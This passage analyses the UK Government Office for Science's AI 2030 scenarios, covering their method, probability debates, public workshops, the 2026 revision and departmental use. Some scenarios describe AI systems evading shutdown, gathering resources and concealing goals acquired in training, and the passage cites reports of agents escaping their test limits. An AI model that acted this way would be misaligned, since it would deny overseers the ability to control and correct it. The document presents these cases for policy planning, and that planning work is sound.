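GO-Science used a similar argument to exclude any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". Most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so it reasoned that a future without such action could not be good. This does not quite follow, because other governments might act, or the technology might prove easier to control than the experts expected. Ritchey allows analysts to exclude combinations on normative grounds if they label the choice clearly, as GO-Science did.

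The exclusion makes the scenarios a demanding test of whether a policy prevents harm, but they are poorly suited to showing what the policy would sacrifice if the harm was never coming. Suppose a department wants every large model to undergo six months of testing before release. In the AI "Wild West" scenario, the delay may seem minor compared with the fraud it prevents. If models were going to be safe anyway, the same rule would delay useful medical tools with no gain in safety. AI Disappoints only partly fills this gap, because misuse is relatively low but so are the benefits that a delay would put at risk.

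GO-Science separately described a positive future with higher productivity, more personalised public services and more free time. This gives officials something to aim for, but it has no scores and does not explain how the world got there, so they cannot use it in the same way as the five scenarios.

### The dispute over probabilities

Not everyone agrees with GO-Science that scenarios should come without probabilities. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, prediction expert J. Peter Scoblic and political scientist Philip Tetlock proposed writing plausible futures and then judging how likely each one is. In a passage quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they complained that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give too narrow a view.

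Scenario planners and forecasters disagree partly about what anyone can know. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that scenario planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge more than whether one is plausible, while forecasters believe they can estimate the odds.

GO-Science had good reasons not to assign a probability to each scenario. The scenarios overlap and do not cover every possibility, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. Each scenario also contains dozens of details, and the chance that all of them come true is close to zero. Busy officials might also plan only for the scenario with the highest probability.

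But a department cannot decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely each scenario is. Suppose a £100 million scheme would prevent £1 billion of losses in a world like the AI "Wild West" and achieve nothing in any other. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the chance of such a world is above 10%. If nobody states a figure, officials have to rely on their own guesses, which colleagues cannot check.

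GO-Science sorted developments into rough grades of likelihood, without giving numbers. It regarded the background trends as more certain, and it listed ten "wildcards", including superintelligence and a leak of the leading company's models, which it considered possible but not likely by 2030.

One compromise is to forecast single events instead of whole scenarios. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a worldwide shortage of data centre capacity pushes developers towards narrower systems. Forecasters could estimate the chance of such a shortage by a given date, and anyone could later check whether it had happened. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, brings forecasters and subject experts together in five steps. It includes material adapted from GO-Science's own *Futures Toolkit* on finding drivers that are both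 important and uncertain. Forecasting and scenario building can therefore start from the same list of drivers, and GO-Science could have estimated the probability of its turning points without giving one for any whole scenario.

### The public workshops

GO-Science and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the research company Thinks to find out what members of the public thought of the scenarios. Thinks chose 32 people in three places to give a mix of backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each person attended two sessions, the first in person and the second online.

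The participants first discussed the relative importance of four factors: AI safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation. They then discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each scenario and returned to the four factors. In the second session they reviewed the researchers' analysis and considered who should do what.

Participants agreed that safety came first, and they held government and regulators responsible for safety and for protecting jobs. They saw the job losses and backlash in AI Disrupts the Workforce as inevitable, although a few thought of them as "teething problems". They preferred AI Disappoints, in which, as one participant put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

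That preference is weak evidence about what the public wants. The participants had no good future to choose from, so they unsurprisingly preferred the least frightening one. They might well have preferred advanced AI that a government had made safe, but GO-Science did not offer them that scenario. The facilitators explained the design at the start and again during the session, but GO-Science accepted that the design had probably made risks more prominent in the discussion than opportunities.

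The scenarios do not explain all of the participants' pessimism, because participants expressed more concern than excitement before seeing any of them. They also discussed the importance of safety beforehand, but GO-Science did not report those views separately from later ones. The definition of safety they received may also have influenced them, because it referred to how likely a system was to make mistakes or be misused, and few people would oppose reducing either.

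Thirty-two people cannot represent the country, and GO-Science said the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. The experts it consulted wanted a much larger public dialogue before anyone designed safety rules.

### Fast work and late publication

The office developed the scenarios quickly for the Bletchley summit, and experts reviewed them quickly, so it warned that some evidence or perspectives might be missing. It also expected parts of the scenarios to become outdated soon and thought they might not suit every question about AI policy.

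Publication took much longer. GO-Science twice said in *Future risks of frontier AI* that the full report would appear "shortly". The report is dated January 2024, but according to the update log on DSIT's page, the department added it on 28 April 2025, 18 months after the summit papers. The log doesn't include a reason for the delay. On the contents page of the 2026 edition of *AI 2030 Scenarios*, GO-Science calls it "the April 2024 report".

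The short narratives had been public since October 2023, so the delay mainly affected the detailed method, the supporting evidence and the workshop findings. For a year and a half, outside researchers could not examine how GO-Science had reduced 32 combinations to five. The turning points of every scenario also fell in 2025, and almost a third of that year had passed before the public could read about them.

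## How the scenarios were revised in 2026 and are used

GO-Science replaced the five scenarios on 15 June 2026, less than fourteen months after publishing the originals in full. In her foreword to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), McLean wrote that it did so because AI had become far more capable, investment and use had grown, and international politics had changed. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on training. The emphasis of US policy moved from safety to growth.

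GO-Science did the work with the AI Security Institute and DSIT, which still oversaw AI policy at the time. One official from the institute and two from the department joined the project team, and 13 government bodies contributed to the workshops. GO-Science also named 16 outside experts who gave advice or reviewed drafts. Only one, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, worked for a leading developer of frontier models. Several study AI's effects on the economy, but the list again includes no one from a trade union.

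### From five uncertainties to six

In response to peer reviewers, GO-Science made labour displacement a separate critical uncertainty. The 2023 axis for use had also covered jobs, which made it hard to describe a world where most people use AI and few lose work to it. The office also moved constraints, such as shortages of chips or data, from the ownership axis to the capability axis, and renamed safety "security".

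| Critical uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and learns from its mistakes |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries control the frontier | Many compete, and models that anyone can download match the closed ones |
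| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life with a great deal of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
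| Global cooperation | Rivalry causes fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry continues, but countries agree on shared standards |

The scale covers only outcomes that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for adoption therefore means widespread use, and a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than it was in June 2026. Unlike the previous version, the adoption axis doesn't link high use to public approval. In one new scenario, AI scores 5 for adoption while large crowds protest against it.

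GO-Science says it used the same method as before. Six axes with two extremes each give 64 combinations instead of 32, but the office's account of how combinations were eliminated and how experts voted covers only the original set. Readers cannot tell whether it repeated those steps or adapted the old scenarios to new evidence.

### The new scenarios and their predecessors

| Scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
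|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, AI share prices fall, employers are cautious, and cyber defences mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts chip supplies and businesses turn to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Small firms benefit, but so do criminals, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

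In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's job. People stay in charge of most tasks in Augmented Growth, and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. In Take-Off, AI speeds up its own development until it outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and the leading system conceals goals it acquired in training.

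Pairing scenarios that have the same capability score reminds officials that the technology alone does not determine the outcome. Because all five other scores differ within each pair, officials cannot tell from the pairs which other factor matters most.

GO-Science explains six score changes in an annex. For example, it raised adoption from 3 to 5 in Transformation Economy because mass job losses would require many firms to use AI. The annex omits four smaller changes. Capability and security each fell by one point in Transformation Economy, while in Take-Off access rose by one point and adoption fell by one. A changed score does not necessarily mean that the scenario changed, because the office also redefined the axes.

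The largest change is the fall in the safety score from 4 in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge to 1 in Take-Off. GO-Science says the lower score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately and brings in material from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had scored 1. In the 2023 version, the system had passed every agreed check, but nobody knew whether the checks were meaningful. A score of 4 described the safeguards well but not the danger. In Take-Off, the narrator says the system is misaligned, although most people in the story do not believe it.

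The new version is clearer, but it no longer includes the hard problem, which officials could consider in 2023, of what to do about a very powerful system that might or might not be safe. In the only scenario with a capability score of 5, the system is now unsafe, and no scenario describes a very powerful system that is safe.

The rewrite also partly closes two gaps in the original set. Take-Off shows that closed models can be dangerous, although still no scenario has secure open models. Augmented Growth adds high cooperation, which the original set lacked.

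### Strains in the new set

In the annex, GO-Science says it raised Slow Burn's access score from 1 to 2, but the narrative gives a score of 3. The annex figure is either an error or left over from an earlier draft, and a team that copies its scores from the annex will be working with a slightly different scenario.

A deeper problem with Augmented Growth is that it depends on safety standards agreed by allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations", although the scenarios are supposed to be policy-off. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, so the UK government must have negotiated and accepted the standards. If a department used the scenario to test whether Britain should pursue such an agreement, the scenario would already include much of the benefit, and the policy would look less useful than it is.

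GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks and opportunities. The scenario's good outcome depends on government action, which somewhat supports the office's reason for excluding favourable futures in 2023.

The economic results also depend on what each scenario assumes about spending. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, half of displaced workers fail to find new jobs. Growth suffers in Transformation Economy because people spend less and profits go abroad, but in Take-Off it matches the post-war boom because asset owners buy luxury goods and companies invest heavily. A department testing a tax on AI profits should check how much its result depends on this difference in spending.

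### Three exercises for users

GO-Science recommends backcasting, stress-testing and an exercise on shocks, all of which it proposed in the first report. The energy system is a realistic case to try them on. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of instructions Britain's electricity system operator issued to balance supply and demand rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. In it, the energy department asks how control and accountability would change if highly autonomous AI worked across the system. The three methods could be tried on a scenario in which the department lets AI issue routine balancing instructions without a human controller approving each one.

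In a stress test, officials ask the same questions about a policy in every scenario. The table uses the four questions from the grid that GO-Science supplied with the 2023 scenarios. Its answers are illustrative and cover two of the new scenarios.

| Question | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the policy easier or harder to deliver? | AI is cheap, but it needs human help from time to time and many voters oppose it | AI makes very few errors, but the US controls access and Britain gets new models months late |
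| Do people in 2030 consider it a success? | Partly; it saves controllers some time | Yes; the grid runs well, and the AI has hidden its aims |
| Who benefits and who loses? | Customers save a little, while the operator pays for both AI and staff | Customers save more but depend on a system that could cut off their power |
| What should the department do now? | Keep enough trained controllers to take over when the AI fails | Keep the controllers, and give them manual controls that the AI cannot reach |

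Keeping trained controllers makes sense in both scenarios, for different reasons, which makes it the kind of robust action a stress test should find. Take-Off also shows a weakness in the second question. People living in that scenario would praise the policy because they do not know what the reader knows. Officials should answer the question twice, once as people in the scenario would and once with the reader's knowledge.

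For backcasting, the department would start with the grid it wants in 2030, perhaps one where AI lowers costs and controllers can take over within minutes, and work back to the present. A full rehearsal of a manual takeover might have to happen by 2029, which would mean writing the rules by 2028 and starting to train staff in 2027. The team would separate steps it controls, such as the operator's rules, from those it can only influence, such as the terms on which a foreign company supplies the AI.

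The exercise on shocks covers policies that fail, trends that stop and unexpected events. The department might ask what would happen if its supplier went bankrupt or a safety check missed a fault. GO-Science's example of an unexpected event, carried over from the 2023 report, is universal support for industry safety standards, although the Augmented Growth scenario now partly depicts such support.

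Users also have to decide for themselves how to tell which scenario is unfolding. GO-Science dropped the early turning points it had included in the 2023 narratives, and the dated events in the new narratives start in 2028.

### The health department's version

The Government Office for Science included one detailed example of how the scenarios have been used, in which the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to test its strategies for the health and care system. The department assumed high AI capability, on the view that what matters for health is how the UK deploys and governs advanced AI and who captures the value. It then reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties. For example, global cooperation became partly a question of whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it.

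The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. It compared their effects on the health and care systems, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Its staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and coded the anonymised transcripts to refine the scenarios.

This was a sensible way to make general scenarios useful to one department, but the three it chose left out both futures in which progress slows. The department therefore did not test how a hospital plan that counts on savings from AI would fare if the savings never arrived. Nor did it examine what would happen if AI start-ups that supply the health service collapsed in a market crash, as many start-ups do in Slow Burn, or if hospitals came to rely on open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

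The department's list of uncertainties omits labour displacement. The workforce comparison would cover some effects on health and care staff, but it would probably miss the effects of job losses elsewhere, such as more illness among the unemployed and less tax revenue to pay for their care. The case study describes only the method, so it does not show whether the department changed any plan as a result.

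### The scenarios and later events

Much of the AI Disappoints scenario is already out of date. In that scenario, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents. But by February 2026, according to figures GO-Science took from the research organisation METR, frontier models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Commons science committee to the minister for AI, refers to reports that several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July. An escape is a safety failure, but AI that cannot carry out several steps alone would be unlikely to manage one.

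The scenario's financial crash did not happen on time either. GO-Science had placed an "AI bust" in 2025, but outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% that year. Slow Burn moves the crash to 2028. AI Disappoints was closer on adoption, since only about one in four firms used AI in early 2026, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms did. In the AI "Wild West" scenario, cheap and capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide in 2025. This turning point was also close to events, as DeepSeek released its model that January.

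Very capable AI with patchy adoption is a fair description of 2026, but in none of the new scenarios does this combination continue until 2030. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if legal, cultural or organisational barriers persist.

The new capability scores may already be too cautious. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere GO-Science quotes a doubling every seven months. In its middle trajectory, which it calls a continuation of current trends, by 2030 AI completes tasks that would take a person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach a working month of 160 hours in spring 2028 at the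 slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one. However, this calculation applies mainly to software, and the trajectory assumes that AI rarely makes errors, which is a much higher standard than 50% success.

The lowest capability score is hardest to interpret in mathematics. GO-Science defines that score for 2030 as AI that supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In June 2026 it wrote that general-purpose systems still struggled to produce original insights, but it saw emerging signs of progress.

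In Slow Burn, the slow trajectory, GO-Science lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where AI far outperforms experts. Mathematics appears only in the list for the middle trajectory. Both lists give examples of "verifiable domains", where a computer can check answers automatically, which lets developers train AI more efficiently. GO-Science's glossary includes certain parts of mathematics in these domains, so by that definition AI would beat experts at some mathematics even in Slow Burn.

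The middle trajectory also requires AI to do most remote jobs, so strength in mathematics alone would not put the world on it. GO-Science warned that gains in mathematics and coding might not transfer to other fields. A new drug, for example, has to be tested in trials rather than checked by computer like a proof. A department using Slow Burn or Open Frontier should still decide how good it assumes AI is at mathematics, particularly if its policy concerns research.

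The OECD has published four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down by 2030, which others can use as a baseline for analysing the effects. GO-Science's closest equivalent is its three capability trajectories, which it set out separately from its narratives for teams that want to work out the consequences themselves. Such trajectories are easier to check against events than full scenarios, but full scenarios let teams test a policy against more conditions.

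### Reception and evidence of use

Little criticism of either scenario report has been published, and much of the coverage only summarises them. After the first report came out in 2025, the law firm Burges Salmon's *Policymaking for frontier AI in 2030* listed the scenarios and attributed the report to DSIT. Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, an entry in a database of regulation, classed the same report as recommendations on AI governance, which makes it look like a proposal when it is an exploration of possible futures.

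*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a short notice from another law firm, Lewis Silkin, announced the 2026 report without comment. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a longer piece from Global Government Forum, described all five scenarios and the exercises but did not assess them.

The Londonderry Chamber, in Northern Ireland, misdescribed the scenarios in a summary for businesses. The five futures it listed, including "AI Everywhere" and "Fragmented World", are not GO-Science's. It also wrote that the scenarios consistently point to changing jobs "rather than the wholesale replacement of workers", but the reverse happens in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the two scenarios with the heaviest job losses.

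There is also little public evidence of how government has used the scenarios. GO-Science says the 2023 scenarios are "in regular demand" and that departments have used them widely, but it names no policy that changed because of them. The health department's project is not evidence that the 2023 scenarios were widely used, because it used the new ones. Departments do much of their planning in private, so the shortage of public examples is only weak evidence that they ignored the 2023 scenarios.
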